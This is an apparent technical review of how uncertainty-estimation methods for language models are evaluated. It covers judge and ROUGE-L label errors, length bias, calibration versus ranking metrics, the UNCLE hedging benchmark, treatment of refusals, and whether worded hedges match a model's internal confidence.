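Independent errors can still make a comparison much less informative. Suppose 90% of the answers are right and the judge mislabels a random tenth of all answers. Half of the answers it marks as wrong are then right, and the two methods score 0.67 and 0.62. In a small test, chance could easily reverse their order.

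In the second case, something affects both the score and the label errors, as answer length can. Sequence probability treats longer answers as more uncertain, and ROUGE-L tends to mark them wrong because the reference is short. Here are four answers to the question "Where did Haagensen grow up?", for which the reference is "Rio de Janeiro". The overlap is ROUGE-L's F1, which combines the share of the answer's words that match with the share of the reference's words that match. Answers with an overlap of at least 0.3 count as right.

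| Answer | Words | Truth | Overlap | Overlap's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rio, Brazil" | 2 | Right | 0.40 | Right |
| "Rio de Contas, Brazil" (another town) | 4 | Wrong | 0.57 | Right |
| A sentence naming Rio de Janeiro | 20 | Right | 0.26 | Wrong |
| A sentence naming Copenhagen | 30 | Wrong | 0 | Wrong |

If the uncertainty score is the number of words in an answer, the AUROC is 0.75 under the true labels, because the right answer is shorter in three of the four right-wrong pairs. In the fourth pair, the right answer has 20 words and the wrong one has 4. Under the overlap labels, the AUROC is 1.0, because both answers labeled right are shorter than both labeled wrong.

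Overlap labels can also lower the score of a better method. Suppose another method gives the four answers uncertainties of 0.1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9. It separates true answers from false ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0, but its AUROC against the overlap labels is only 0.75, which is lower than the result for counting words.

Santilli and colleagues tested seven correctness functions with eight uncertainty methods, four models and four sets of questions. The ranking of the methods depended on the correctness function. Answer length alone was competitive when the labels came from word overlap or from similarity between numerical representations of the texts, but it came last when the labels came from model judges.

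Four people also compared each of 450 answers with its reference. The model judges that agreed with them best and were the least biased by length were Qwen2.5-72B with a written prompt and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to compare texts. The study used one-sentence answers, so the result may not apply to whole biographies.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found a similar effect when it tested Mistral 7B on questions that people had typed into Google. With ROUGE-L labels, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.85 and semantic entropy had 0.84. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, perplexity fell to 0.58 and semantic entropy to 0.73. (The paper describes perplexity's fall as 45.9%, but that is relative to the lower figure. Relative to the original one, it is 31%.)

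People then graded 200 of the answers. Agreement with their grades, measured by kappa, was 0.72 for the judge and 0.14 for ROUGE-L. The researchers had deliberately included many answers on which the judge and ROUGE-L disagreed, so the gap would probably be smaller in an ordinary sample.

Researchers can make a method look better than it is, even unintentionally, by choosing a correctness function that suits it. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) used an average over several model judges as their standard, and perplexity was among the three best methods in 12.5% of tests. When they instead chose the correctness function that suited perplexity best, the figure rose to 44%. The same change raised the figure for answer length from 31% to 56%.

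### What model judges get wrong

A judge's instructions can matter more than its ability. If the reference is only "Rio de Janeiro" and the answer adds that Haagensen is an actor, one judge may accept the addition because it is true, while another may reject it because it isn't in the reference. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) tested both criteria on 900 answers from three small models. One person had labelled all the answers for factual correctness, and a second labelled 300 of them, with a kappa of 0.81 between the two.

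The table gives the range of each judge's kappa with the first person across the three models' answers.

| Judge | Told to require support from the reference | Told to judge factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02–0.31 | 0.62–0.78 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.19–0.53 | 0.63–0.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69–0.74 | 0.71–0.76 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.23–0.37 | 0.22–0.47 |

With the first prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected 144 of Mistral 7B's 147 correct answers, so even a very capable judge needs testing with the exact prompt it will get. Claude Opus 4.7 judged sensibly with either prompt. Llama 3 8B still missed 117 of Mistral's 153 wrong answers with the better prompt.

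This kind of error can also bring back the length bias, since longer answers have more room for additions. GPT-5.4 rejected 98% of the correct answers by Mistral, whose answers were longer, and about two-thirds of the correct answers by the other two models. When Valjakka and colleagues removed the extra material from a set of answers, the share of correct answers that a judge rejected fell from 53% to 23%. The low length bias that Santilli and colleagues found may therefore depend on their judges and prompt.

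The labels also vary between judges. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that with a single judge, the AUROC could have a standard deviation of 0.04, as large as many differences between methods. They recommend calculating the AUROC separately with several judges and prompts, then averaging the results. Using four judges cut the standard deviation by about half, and using more than ten added little. Averaging can't remove an error that all the judges make, so Ielanskyi and colleagues also recommend tasks whose answers can be checked exactly, such as coding problems checked by running tests.

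Another approach is to keep only the answers for which the judges agree on every claim. Dentan and colleagues did this for MUCH, using GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as judges. The remaining labels matched those of two human annotators well, with kappas of 0.82 and 0.85. But the dropped answers averaged 8.5 claims, compared with 4.3 for those kept, so the filter removed many of the longer and more difficult answers. Both judges also come from OpenAI and may make some of the same mistakes, which this filter can't detect.

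Researchers also have to decide how to label a refusal. *The Illusion of Progress* counts it as an error, while MUCH and *CHORD* (2026) give it the same label as a correct answer. FActScore leaves it out. If a model says "I don't know" in every sample, a sampling-based method reports low uncertainty, which counts as a failure if refusals are labeled as errors and a success if they are labeled as correct.

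### When the score and the labels share a part

Santilli and colleagues recommend using language models as judges but warn against using the same model as both the judge and part of the uncertainty method. The model's mistakes would then affect both the correctness judgments and the uncertainty scores, which could make the method look better than it is. The researchers expect the effect to be limited because judges make relatively few errors.

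Min and colleagues describe a case in which LLaMA 7B made the same mistake in two checks. A sampled biography described the architect Samuel Oboh as Nigerian, while Wikipedia described him as Canadian. LLaMA 7B judged the claim true whether it compared it with other sampled biographies or with passages from Wikipedia. The researchers attribute this to a strong association between the name and the nationality. If the second check had provided the labels, the first check's wrong answer would have been counted as correct.

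*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) has a similar weakness, because its main experiments used one Qwen model both to write answers and to evaluate them. Its best method, with an AUROC of 0.83, also relies on a model judge to group sampled answers by meaning. If the same judge is too strict about wording, it will put equivalent answers in separate groups, which lowers the method's confidence, and it may also mark correct answers wrong. The researchers repeated the tests on nine more models and said this ruled out judge bias, but they used the same judge each time, and they would have needed to change it to test for that bias.

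LUQ-Atomic and FActScore both use ChatGPT to extract claims. If ChatGPT lists a well-known fact three times, that fact counts three times in both LUQ-Atomic's confidence and the factuality score, which could strengthen their correlation. A fairer comparison would use a different extractor for the score.

Even if LUQ and FActScore share no component, a subject's obscurity could affect the scores from both. LUQ tends to give higher uncertainty for little-known people. Their Wikipedia pages are often short, so FActScore may also reject more true claims about them.

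The human check of LUQ allows a rough test for such shared errors. Ignoring minus signs, the human grades had a correlation of 0.69 with LUQ and 0.88 with FActScore. If FActScore were those grades plus random error, its correlation with LUQ should be about 0.88 × 0.69, or 0.61. It was 0.73, and the other six methods in that check also had stronger correlations with FActScore than with the human grades. FActScore may share some errors with the uncertainty scores, or the three-point human grades may have been noisy, but fifty biographies are too few to tell.

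Methods that learn from labels carry a similar risk. A classifier trained on ROUGE-L labels can learn to rate long answers as less likely to be correct, and it will then do well in a test that uses ROUGE-L. The evaluation of expressed uncertainty could be affected too, because a judge may react to the style of an answer. If it marks "I believe he is Brazilian" wrong more often than "He is Brazilian", the model's hedges will seem to match its errors more closely than they do. Santilli and colleagues raise wording and style as possible problems but don't test them.

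### Checking the labels before trusting a comparison

Anyone comparing uncertainty methods can check for most of these problems with a few hours of grading:

1. Write down what counts as right, including how to treat true additions, subjective claims and refusals, and give the judge the same rules.
2. List every model and processing step behind the scores and the labels. If anything appears on both sides, replace it on one of them.
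3. Have two people label about 200 items without seeing the scores or the judge's labels. Let them use sources besides the one the judge used.
4. Take the items that people consider right, and compare the uncertainty scores of those the judge labelled right with those it labelled wrong. Do the same for the items that people consider wrong. A clear difference in either group means that the errors are not independent of the score. Repeat this with length in place of the score.
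5. Run the whole comparison again with a judge from another developer, and include answer length as one of the methods. Treat a lead as real only if it survives the change of judge.

If the judge mislabels 10% of the 200 items, there are only about 20 errors to use in the fourth step. That is enough to reveal a strong bias like the one in the four-answer example, but not to rule out a bias that could produce a lead of 0.01 or 0.02.

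## Measuring scores and worded doubt fairly

Even with perfect labels, a comparison between two methods can depend on the measure. In their tests of LoVeC, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also prompted the untrained Llama 3 8B for a confidence score after each sentence. The table compares the untrained model with LUQ on WildHallu, with all figures multiplied by 100.

| Method | Brier score | Calibration error | Rank correlation |
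|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model's own confidence | 10.8 | 6.0 | 9.1 |
| LUQ | 14.5 | 21.5 | 56.8 |

The untrained model has a better Brier score and a much lower calibration error than LUQ, but its scores are almost useless for finding the doubtful sentences. LUQ ranks sentences far better, although its scores poorly match how often the sentences are true.

### Calibrated but uninformative

Suppose a biography has ten sentences, eight of them true. One method gives every sentence a confidence of 0.8. Another gives 0.5 to each true sentence and 0.1 to each false one.

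| | Constant score | Varying score |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.42 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The constant score has the better Brier score, although only the varying score can find the two false sentences. To see why, put sentences with the same confidence $c_k$ into a group. If the group contains a share $w_k$ of all sentences, a share $f_k$ of the group is true, and $\bar f$ is the share true overall, then

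$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k w_k (c_k - f_k)^2 \;-\; \sum_k w_k (f_k - \bar f)^2 \;+\; \bar f(1-\bar f)$$

The first term is the penalty for miscalibration, the second is the credit for separating true sentences from false ones, and the third depends only on the text. The constant score gets 0 − 0 + 0.16 = 0.16. The varying score gets 0.20 − 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.20, because its penalty for miscalibration is larger than its credit for separation, even though that credit is the maximum available.

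The untrained Llama probably gave nearly constant scores. Widely varying random scores would also rank badly, but their Brier score would be worse. Llama's results on biographies, where small models get fewer facts right, also fit this explanation. Its calibration error there was four times as high, and its Brier score was slightly worse than LUQ's. A model that is about equally confident everywhere will look well calibrated on any test set where its accuracy matches that confidence.

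### Rescaling the scores

Graded examples can correct a score that ranks well but has the wrong scale. One sets aside some sentences that won't be in the final test, grades them, and finds out what share is true at each score. Here is an invented example with 200 sentences:

| Raw score | Graded sentences | True | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.2 | 50 | 20 | 0.40 |
| About 0.4 | 50 | 35 | 0.70 |
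| About 0.6 | 100 | 90 | 0.90 |

A new sentence with a raw score of 0.4 then gets 0.7. Researchers often fit a smooth curve instead of using a table. As long as the curve always rises, the sentences stay in the same order, so the AUROC and the rank correlation don't change. Rescaling a constant score only produces another constant, which still can't rank the sentences.

Even a crude correction might put LUQ ahead of the untrained model on WildHallu. If each method's scores are all off in the same direction, a constant shift like the one estimated earlier for biographies would lower LUQ's Brier score from 14.5 to about 9.9 and the untrained model's from 10.8 to about 10.4.

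The correction also has to work on new subjects. LUQ's calibration error was 21.5 on WildHallu and 29.5 on biographies. If the errors are in the same direction on both, a shift chosen on WildHallu would still leave an error of at least 8 on biographies.

How well confidence ranks the pieces of an answer also depends on their size. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* introduces SALT, a benchmark of long tasks with exact answers, so researchers can check each small part without a judge. In tests of more than 50 models, confidence ranked large chunks of an answer reasonably well but often failed on small ones. The study also found that step-by-step reasoning can make answers more accurate but the confidence ranking worse.

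### Why hedges need different measures

The sentence "I'm not sure where Haagensen was born" has no confidence score and doesn't name a birthplace that a judge could mark right or wrong, and both are required to compute AUROC or calibration error. One could score a hedge as 0 and a plain statement as 1, but an AUROC based on two values describes only one cut-off. Band and colleagues get numbers from hedged text by asking what a reader would conclude, so the result depends on the reader.

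Models also differ in which facts they hedge. Suppose one model expresses doubt about Haagensen's first album, another expresses doubt about his birthplace, and a third mentions neither. Because the hedges concern different facts, comparing how often they are justified doesn't show which model is better at flagging what it is likely to get wrong.

### How UNCLE makes hedges comparable

Yang and colleagues address this in UNCLE by telling every model which facts to cover. A typical prompt asks for a paragraph introducing the film *V for Vendetta*, including its length, original language, production designer, producer, distribution format and awards. Each fact, which the researchers call an aspect, also has a short question and a reference answer.

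The benchmark has 3,932 long questions about 1,066 people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases, and more than 20,000 short ones. The aspects and answers come from Wikidata, a database of facts linked to Wikipedia. The researchers chose common properties for each subject area and removed unsuitable ones such as database identifiers. Some reference answers are still too narrow. The only distribution format listed for *V for Vendetta* is "video on demand", so a judge could mark a model wrong for correctly naming another format.

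The evaluation has four steps:

1. Ask the model each short question five times at a temperature of 1. If at least one answer is right, the aspect counts as known. Otherwise it counts as unknown.
2. Ask the long question, with an instruction to express uncertainty about any aspect the model is unsure of.
3. Have GPT-4o label each aspect of the answer as right, wrong or hedged.
4. Count the combinations and calculate five metrics.

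Suppose a biography has to cover ten aspects of Haagensen's life, with these results:

| | Right | Wrong | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known (7) | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Unknown (3) | 0 | 2 | 1 |

| Metric | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Share of unhedged aspects that are right | 6/9 = 66.7% |
| Uncertain accuracy | Share of hedged aspects that are unknown | 1/1 = 100% |
| Known-to-correct rate | Share of known aspects that are right | 6/7 = 85.7% |
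| Unknown-to-uncertain rate | Share of unknown aspects that are hedged | 1/3 = 33.3% |
| Expression accuracy | Share of all aspects that are known and right, or unknown and hedged | 7/10 = 70% |

No single metric is enough. The uncertain accuracy of 100% is based on one hedge, and the model still stated two things it didn't know. A model that never hedged but got all seven known aspects right would have the same expression accuracy, 70%. A model that hedged on every aspect would have an unknown-to-uncertain rate of 100% and a known-to-correct rate of zero.

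### How rarely models hedged

The researchers tested ten models, all from 2024 or earlier. The table gives results for six of them on long answers. The share of unknown aspects is calculated from the published metrics.

| Model | Aspects that are unknown | Hedged aspects that are unknown | Unknown aspects hedged | Known aspects right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15% | 13.8% | 6.0% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 23% | 40.0% | 0.8% | 85.4% |
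| Qwen2 72B | 32% | 44.3% | 2.8% | 84.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 41.2% | 1.1% | 81.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 42% | 46.7% | 2.2% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 51% | 57.8% | 4.0% | 79.9% |

All ten models were prompted to express doubt, but they rarely hedged on aspects outside their knowledge. GPT-4 had the highest rate, at 6.0%.

In the long answers, the open models' hedges fell on unknown aspects more often than the closed models' did, partly because so many aspects were unknown to the open models. About half were unknown to Qwen2 7B, so hedges placed at random would have an uncertain accuracy of about 51%, not far below the model's actual 57.8%. GPT-4's hedges were no better than random by this standard. Llama 3 70B's were clearly better, but it hedged only about one aspect in 200.

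Some of the figures for short answers can't be right. GPT-4's figures imply that it hedged on more than twice as many known aspects as it failed to answer correctly.

UNCLE also treats all hedges alike, whether the model lacks the knowledge or the question is unclear. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) tested 18 frontier models on that distinction with more than 3,500 questions. The models struggled to tell the two kinds of doubt apart, and those that answered accurately weren't necessarily good at it.

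### What training changed

Yang and colleagues then trained three versions each of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to hedge. One version was trained on long answers with reworded claims, as in LoGU, another on short answers, some of them "I don't know", and the third on a mixture with 70% long answers. All three had the same amount of training data, none of it from UNCLE.

Training on long answers raised the share of unknown aspects that Llama hedged from 1.1% to 40.7%, and training on the mixture raised it to 34.2%. But the share of known aspects it got right fell from 81.6% to 57.6% with long answers and 65.7% with the mixture. Expression accuracy hardly changed, rising from 50.7% to 51.1% and 53.6%, respectively. The next table converts the published metrics into counts for 100 aspects.

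| Llama 3 8B, long answers | Prompt only | Trained on long answers | Trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 57 | 38 | 45 |
| Wrong or left out | 42 | 36 | 32 |
| Hedged, unknown | 0.4 | 16 | 13 |
| Hedged, known | 0.6 | 11 | 10 |

(The judge's instructions count an aspect as wrong if the answer doesn't mention it. This stops a model from improving its results by leaving out whatever it doubts, but it also treats silence as no better than a false statement.)

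The mixture removed about ten wrong or missing aspects and 13 correct ones. That is worthwhile only if avoiding an error matters at least 1.3 times as much as keeping a true statement. For training on long answers alone, that ratio would have to be at least about 3.3. Such training could suit a medical reference but might annoy people using a chatbot for trivia.

Prompting could also make Llama hedge far too much. When prompted with pairs of good and bad examples for the short questions, it hedged 92.1% of the unknown aspects but answered only 13.9% of the known ones correctly.

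### "Known" is also an estimate

A model can get one answer out of five right by guessing. The table shows how likely an aspect is to count as known, depending on how often the model answers correctly.

| Chance that one sample is right | Counts as known with 5 samples | With 20 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 64% |
| 20% | 67% | 99% |
| 50% | 97% | Almost 100% |

A model that names Haagensen's birthplace correctly only one time in five should express doubt, but UNCLE will probably classify the birthplace as known and count the doubt as a mistake. UNCLE suggests that more samples could improve the test, but under the present rule, more samples would make even more guesses count as known. Its other suggestion, a separate category for facts the model may know, deals with the problem better.

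The published figures imply that the untrained Llama 3 8B, in its long answers, was correct on about 18% of the aspects counted as unknown to it. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses. The judge may have marked others correct because its instructions accept an incomplete answer if it contains nothing false.

UNCLE could also help compare a model's hedges with a post-hoc score. If the model hedges 23 aspects out of 100, one can flag the 23 aspects with the lowest confidence scores and calculate the same metrics for both sets, so that neither method gains from flagging more. But a sampling-based score would have an advantage if it used the same five samples used to determine which aspects count as known.

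### Fixed text and free text

When a method writes the text it scores, it can change how hard the test is. For example, "Haagensen is an actor" is easier to score than a sentence about his birthplace. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues therefore tested LoVeC in two settings. In free-form tagging, the model writes the answer and the scores together. In iterative tagging, it receives an answer that the untrained model has already written and scores it one sentence at a time.

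These are the results for Llama 3 8B trained with GRPO, multiplied by 100:

| | Biographies: calibration error | Rank correlation | WildHallu: calibration error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUQ | 29.5 | 63.8 | 21.5 | 56.8 |
| LoVeC, fixed text | 4.2 | 64.7 | 2.5 | 57.0 |
| LoVeC, free text | 11.1 | 68.7 | 8.2 | 63.1 |

LoVeC's small lead over LUQ in ranking grows to five or six points when it writes its own text, but then its calibration error is more than twice as high. The trained models' answers were about as long and accurate as the untrained model's, so LoVeC didn't gain its lead by writing less. Its answers could still contain a wider mix of easy and difficult sentences, which would make ranking easier.

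Fixed text is better for comparing how accurately the methods score sentences. Free text shows what users will get, including any effect of the training on the answer itself.

Even when the text is fixed, results depend on what the model is given while scoring it. LoVeC's input normally includes the scores it gave to earlier sentences. When the researchers hid those scores, the GRPO version's rank correlation on WildHallu fell from 57.0 to 43.0. They conclude that the earlier scores help the model focus on the current sentence. But the model was trained on texts that included the scores, so the unfamiliar format may also have lowered the correlation.

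### Refusals

If a model declines to write a biography, it makes no claims to grade. Leaving out such questions can make a cautious model look more accurate than it would be if it answered everything. The penalty used for LUQ-Ensemble gives each refusal a factuality of zero and an uncertainty of one, which lowers GPT-4's average factuality in the LUQ paper from 80.8% to 72.1%.

The penalty makes sense for someone who needs an answer, but it can distort a test of an uncertainty score. Here is an invented example:

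| Question | Uncertainty | Factuality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 90% |
| 5 (refused) | 1.0 | 0% |

Among the four answered questions, the correlation between uncertainty and factuality is zero. Including the refusal makes it −0.98, even though the score doesn't help predict how factual the answers are. It is clearer to report how many questions the model answered, then give the factuality and the correlation for those answers only.

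UNCLE counts a refusal to answer as expressing doubt about every aspect. The model gets credit for the aspects it doesn't know and loses credit for the ones it knows, which seems fair for long answers.

Excluding individual samples that are refusals can also hide uncertainty. Matta and colleagues calculate a model's confidence in an answer as the share of samples that agree with it, after removing refusals. If 12 of 16 samples are "I don't know" and the other four are "Copenhagen", the model's confidence in Copenhagen is 100%.

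### Testing whether confidences fit together

Matta and colleagues argued in July 2026 that calibration is not enough, partly because a constant score can achieve it. They proposed a set of tests called C1, which keeps calibration and AUROC but adds checks on whether a model's confidences are consistent with one another:

| Check | Example |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | Confidences in Rio, Copenhagen and every other possible birthplace add up to 1 |
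| Conjunction | Confidence in a two-step question equals the product of the confidences in its steps |
| Entailment | Confidence in a two-step question is no higher than in its second step alone |
| Prompt invariance | "Where was he born?" and "What is his birthplace?" get the same confidence |
| Answer invariance | "Rio" and "Rio de Janeiro" get the same confidence |

These checks were tested mainly on a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters. The table compares the model's elicited confidence with agreement among 16 samples.

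| Measure | Elicited confidence | Agreement among samples |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap in normalisation | 5.06 | 0 |
| Average gap in conjunction | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Entailment violations | 4.9% | 31.0% |
| Average gap between paraphrased prompts | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Calibration error | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| AUROC | 0.56 | 0.83 |

Elicited confidence passes several checks only because it is nearly always close to 1. Multiplying scores near 1 gives another score near 1, and paraphrasing a question can't change much if every answer gets the same score. But elicited confidence can fail the normalisation check, which requires the scores for competing answers to add up to 1. If a model gives six different birthplaces in different samples and assigns 0.95 to each, the total is 5.7. Agreement among samples always passes this check because it measures each answer's share of the samples, and the shares must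 add up to 1.

A constant high score looks well calibrated only when most answers are right. The researchers say that calibration error favors scores bunched near 1, but in their own results elicited confidence had by far the worse calibration error, because the questions were difficult and the model was often wrong.

The entailment result is also hard to interpret. For example, a model might be asked "Where did the actor who played Shaggy in *City of God* grow up?" The actor is Haagensen, but the model might think there is a 50% chance that it was another Brazilian. If the model is certain that the other actor grew up in Rio and 60% sure that Haagensen did, its confidence in "Rio" should be 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8. If it is then told that the actor is Haagensen, its confidence should be 0.6. The test would count this as a violation, although the model's beliefs are consistent. The paper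 defines a correct answer to the whole question as getting both steps right, but its measure groups samples by their final answer.

Chance could add more violations. If the true confidence is 0.7 for both questions and each is estimated from 16 samples, the two-step question will get the higher estimate about 42% of the time. The reported 31% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often the model's beliefs conflict.

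The experiments used short answers, but atomic claims from a biography would allow a cleaner entailment test. "Haagensen was born in Copenhagen" can't be true unless "Haagensen was born in Denmark" is also true, so a method should never give the first claim a higher confidence than the second. This check doesn't require knowing where he was born, so it is easy to add to a test with graded claims. It can't replace the grades, because a method that gives both claims the same high confidence would pass even if both were false.

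## Choosing between a computed score and expressed doubt

A developer whose model gets Haagensen's birthplace wrong can show readers a score beside the sentence, or try to get the model to write "I'm not sure where he was born". The better choice depends on accuracy, what the developer can access, and who has to act on the warning.

| | Agreement among samples | Simple token probabilities | Elicited confidence | Doubt written in the answer |
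|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Text | Probabilities | Text | Text to prompt for it, weights to train it |
| Extra generation | About five more answers | None | A short reply per claim | A few words or tokens |
| Delay | Samples, then comparisons | Almost none | The extra replies | Almost none |
| Points to a statement | If each claim has its own score | If each claim has its own score | If asked about each claim | If the hedge is specific |
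| Software can use it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Numbers easily, words less so |
| Reader sees it | Only if the interface shows it | Only if the interface shows it | Only if the interface shows it | Yes |

A system can generate the extra samples at the same time as the original answer, which shortens the delay but doesn't lower the cost. A number that the model writes after each sentence, as in LoVeC, is visible to readers and easy for software to use, but small models needed training before their numbers were very informative.

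### A test in which asking beat LUQ

*Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) compared elicited confidence with three sampling-based scores. An argumentative language model decides whether a claim is true by writing one argument for it and one against it, then weighing the two. For the claim "Haagensen grew up in Rio", the opposing argument might be that his surname is Scandinavian.

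Each argument gets a confidence, $s$ for the supporting one and $a$ for the attacking one. The claim starts with a score of $b$, which the arguments then raise or lower:

$$\text{final score} = \begin{cases} b + (1-b)(s-a) & \text{if } s \ge a \\ b - b\,(a-s) & \text{if } s < a \end{cases}$$

The system accepts the claim if the final score is above 0.5. With $b = 0.5$, $s = 0.8$ and $a = 0.3$, the score is 0.75, so the system accepts that Haagensen grew up in Rio. In a deeper version, each argument has its own supporting and attacking arguments.

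The researchers tested each confidence method by how often the final verdicts were right, without grading the arguments themselves. They used 500 claims from each of three datasets. For each dataset, they ran Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o mini at both depths, and set $b$ either to 0.5 or by prompting the model, for 36 configurations in total. They left out semantic entropy for GPT-4o mini because it needs token probabilities.

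The last two columns are averages of the published accuracies.

| Method | Best or tied | Not significantly worse than the best | Accuracy, $b = 0.5$ | Accuracy, $b$ from prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a number | 25 of 36 | 11 | 64.4% | 68.3% |
| LUQ | 10 of 36 | 13 | 57.4% | 67.2% |
| Semantic entropy | 1 of 24 | 15 | 54.3% | 63.7% |
| Eccentricity | 1 of 36 | 8 | 50.8% | 64.4% |

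(On the two models that semantic entropy covers, asking averaged 62.2% and 64.6%.)

Asking the model was therefore the best method, or not significantly worse than the best, in all 36 configurations. Its largest deficit was 2.8 percentage points, against LUQ. LUQ was best in all four configurations that combined Llama 3.1 with StrategyClaim, a set of claims that take several steps of reasoning to check. Asking also had the best Brier score in 18 configurations, compared with nine for LUQ.

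Asking the model beat LUQ by 7.0 points when every claim had a starting score $b$ of 0.5, but by only 1.1 points when the model supplied $b$. A starting score from the model is itself an elicited confidence, and it can outweigh the arguments. If $b$ is 0.9 and the attacking argument leads by 0.4, the final score is still 0.54. LUQ's verdicts therefore also relied on asking the model in half the configurations. The configurations with $b = 0.5$ are the cleaner comparison, and asking the model had the larger lead in them.

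The study has several weaknesses. The models were small, the researchers compressed the two open ones to save memory, and they ran each configuration only once. They also used LM-Polygraph's version of LUQ, which doesn't split texts into sentences. The lack of splitting probably matters less here than for biographies, because the prompt asked for "a single short argument".

The researchers also had to rescale the sampling-based scores to lie between 0 and 1. They did this by sorting the scores into 20 groups of equal size, and they suspect that it hurt those methods. It can't be the main reason that asking the model did better, at least if they rescaled supporting and attacking arguments together. With one argument on each side and $b = 0.5$, the verdict depends only on which argument has the higher confidence, and the rescaling preserves that order apart from occasional ties. Asking still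 led LUQ by 6.7 points in those configurations.

A more likely reason is that the methods measured different things. With the prompt, the model read the argument and the claim, then judged how compelling the argument was, including how well it supported or refuted the claim. LUQ measured only how much ten sampled arguments agreed. It may therefore assign low confidence when a model gives a different good argument for a true claim each time, and high confidence when the model repeats one popular but bad argument for a misconception. The result is good evidence for asking a model to weigh arguments, but it says little about how best to find a factual error such as a false birthplace in a biography.

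### Why the comparisons disagree

Bouchard and colleagues found that, for claims in biographies, comparing sampled answers clearly beat asking the model how confident it was. Disagreement between samples is a better warning of error in biographies because facts such as a birthplace have one right answer. The models also had only six phrases for expressing confidence, which produces more ties than a percentage would.

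The choice also depends on how much text each score covers. A model may have difficulty giving a single confidence score for a biography with 25 claims. Meyer and colleagues found that asking a model for its confidence worked better than sampling for two recent models, but their questions had short answers.

Training can change how the two methods compare, even on the same task. Before LoVeC's training, Llama 3 8B's stated confidence was almost unrelated to the truth of its biographies, but afterwards it ranked them about as well as LUQ did. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) tested 23 versions of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Ordinary instruction tuning generally improved the calibration of stated confidence but worsened that of token probabilities and agreement among samples.

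On their main test, multiple-choice questions in seven languages, token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among ten samples, then hedges converted into numbers. Percentages the model stated came last, the opposite of what Zhou and colleagues found. But this ordering reflects calibration, whereas the verdicts in Zhou and colleagues' simplest configurations depended only on ranking.

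Even the format of the question can change which measure is better calibrated. When Terranova and colleagues removed the answer options for some of the models, hedges had a calibration error of 0.49, compared with 0.54 for the average token probability. Without options, token probabilities partly reflect how natural the answer's wording is.

A decisive comparison would test every method on the same finished answers, split into the same claims and graded by people. Each method would get its best available prompt, the same graded examples for rescaling, and a similar amount of computation. The comparison would include current models and repeated runs, and would report ranking separately from calibration. Worded hedges could be included by having each method flag the same number of claims. Researchers could then give people the flagged texts and a limited time to check them, and count the errors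 those people find.

### Does worded doubt match the model's own uncertainty?

A hedge can be wrong about the world and still be honest about the model. If 12 of 20 new answers contradict "Copenhagen", a model that writes "he may have been born in Copenhagen" is reporting its own uncertainty fairly. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, call this faithfulness. For an answer with $N$ claims, they define it as

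$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \big|\,\text{dec}(A_n) - \text{conf}(A_n)\,\big|$$

Here $\text{conf}$ is the share of new answers that don't contradict claim $A_n$, and $\text{dec}$ is the claim's decisiveness, which is how likely a reader would think the claim is to be true from its wording alone. In the example, the confidence is 0.4. Stating "Copenhagen" flatly has a decisiveness of 1 and a faithfulness of 0.4, while a hedge that readers take to mean 40% has a faithfulness of 1.

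To compare models, the researchers sort answers into ten bands of confidence, average the faithfulness in each band, then average those ten results. A model that never hedges scores 0.5. Five GPT and Gemini models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 on short factual questions with an ordinary prompt. Prompts that asked for hedges often had almost no effect, but they raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra.

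These scores need careful interpretation, because a model that hedged every answer to a decisiveness of 0.5 would score 0.75, higher than any model in the study, even though its hedges would carry no information. The researchers' plots of decisiveness against confidence are better evidence of the problem, because they show a weak relationship even for two of the best combinations of model and prompt.

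Later tests support the same conclusion. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on ten datasets. Average faithfulness scores were 0.36 to 0.54 when the prompt didn't ask for hedges, and 0.50 to 0.62 with the best simple prompt for each dataset. Prompts that told models to reflect on their own confidence improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the resulting answers over those from a simple prompt 83% of the time.

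Liu and colleagues also report that two methods designed to make confidence match the facts reduced faithfulness to between 0.10 and 0.29. That evidence is doubtful because the lowest possible score is 0.25 if all ten bands contain answers, and nearly all of these figures are below it. Counting empty bands as zero could explain the low scores.

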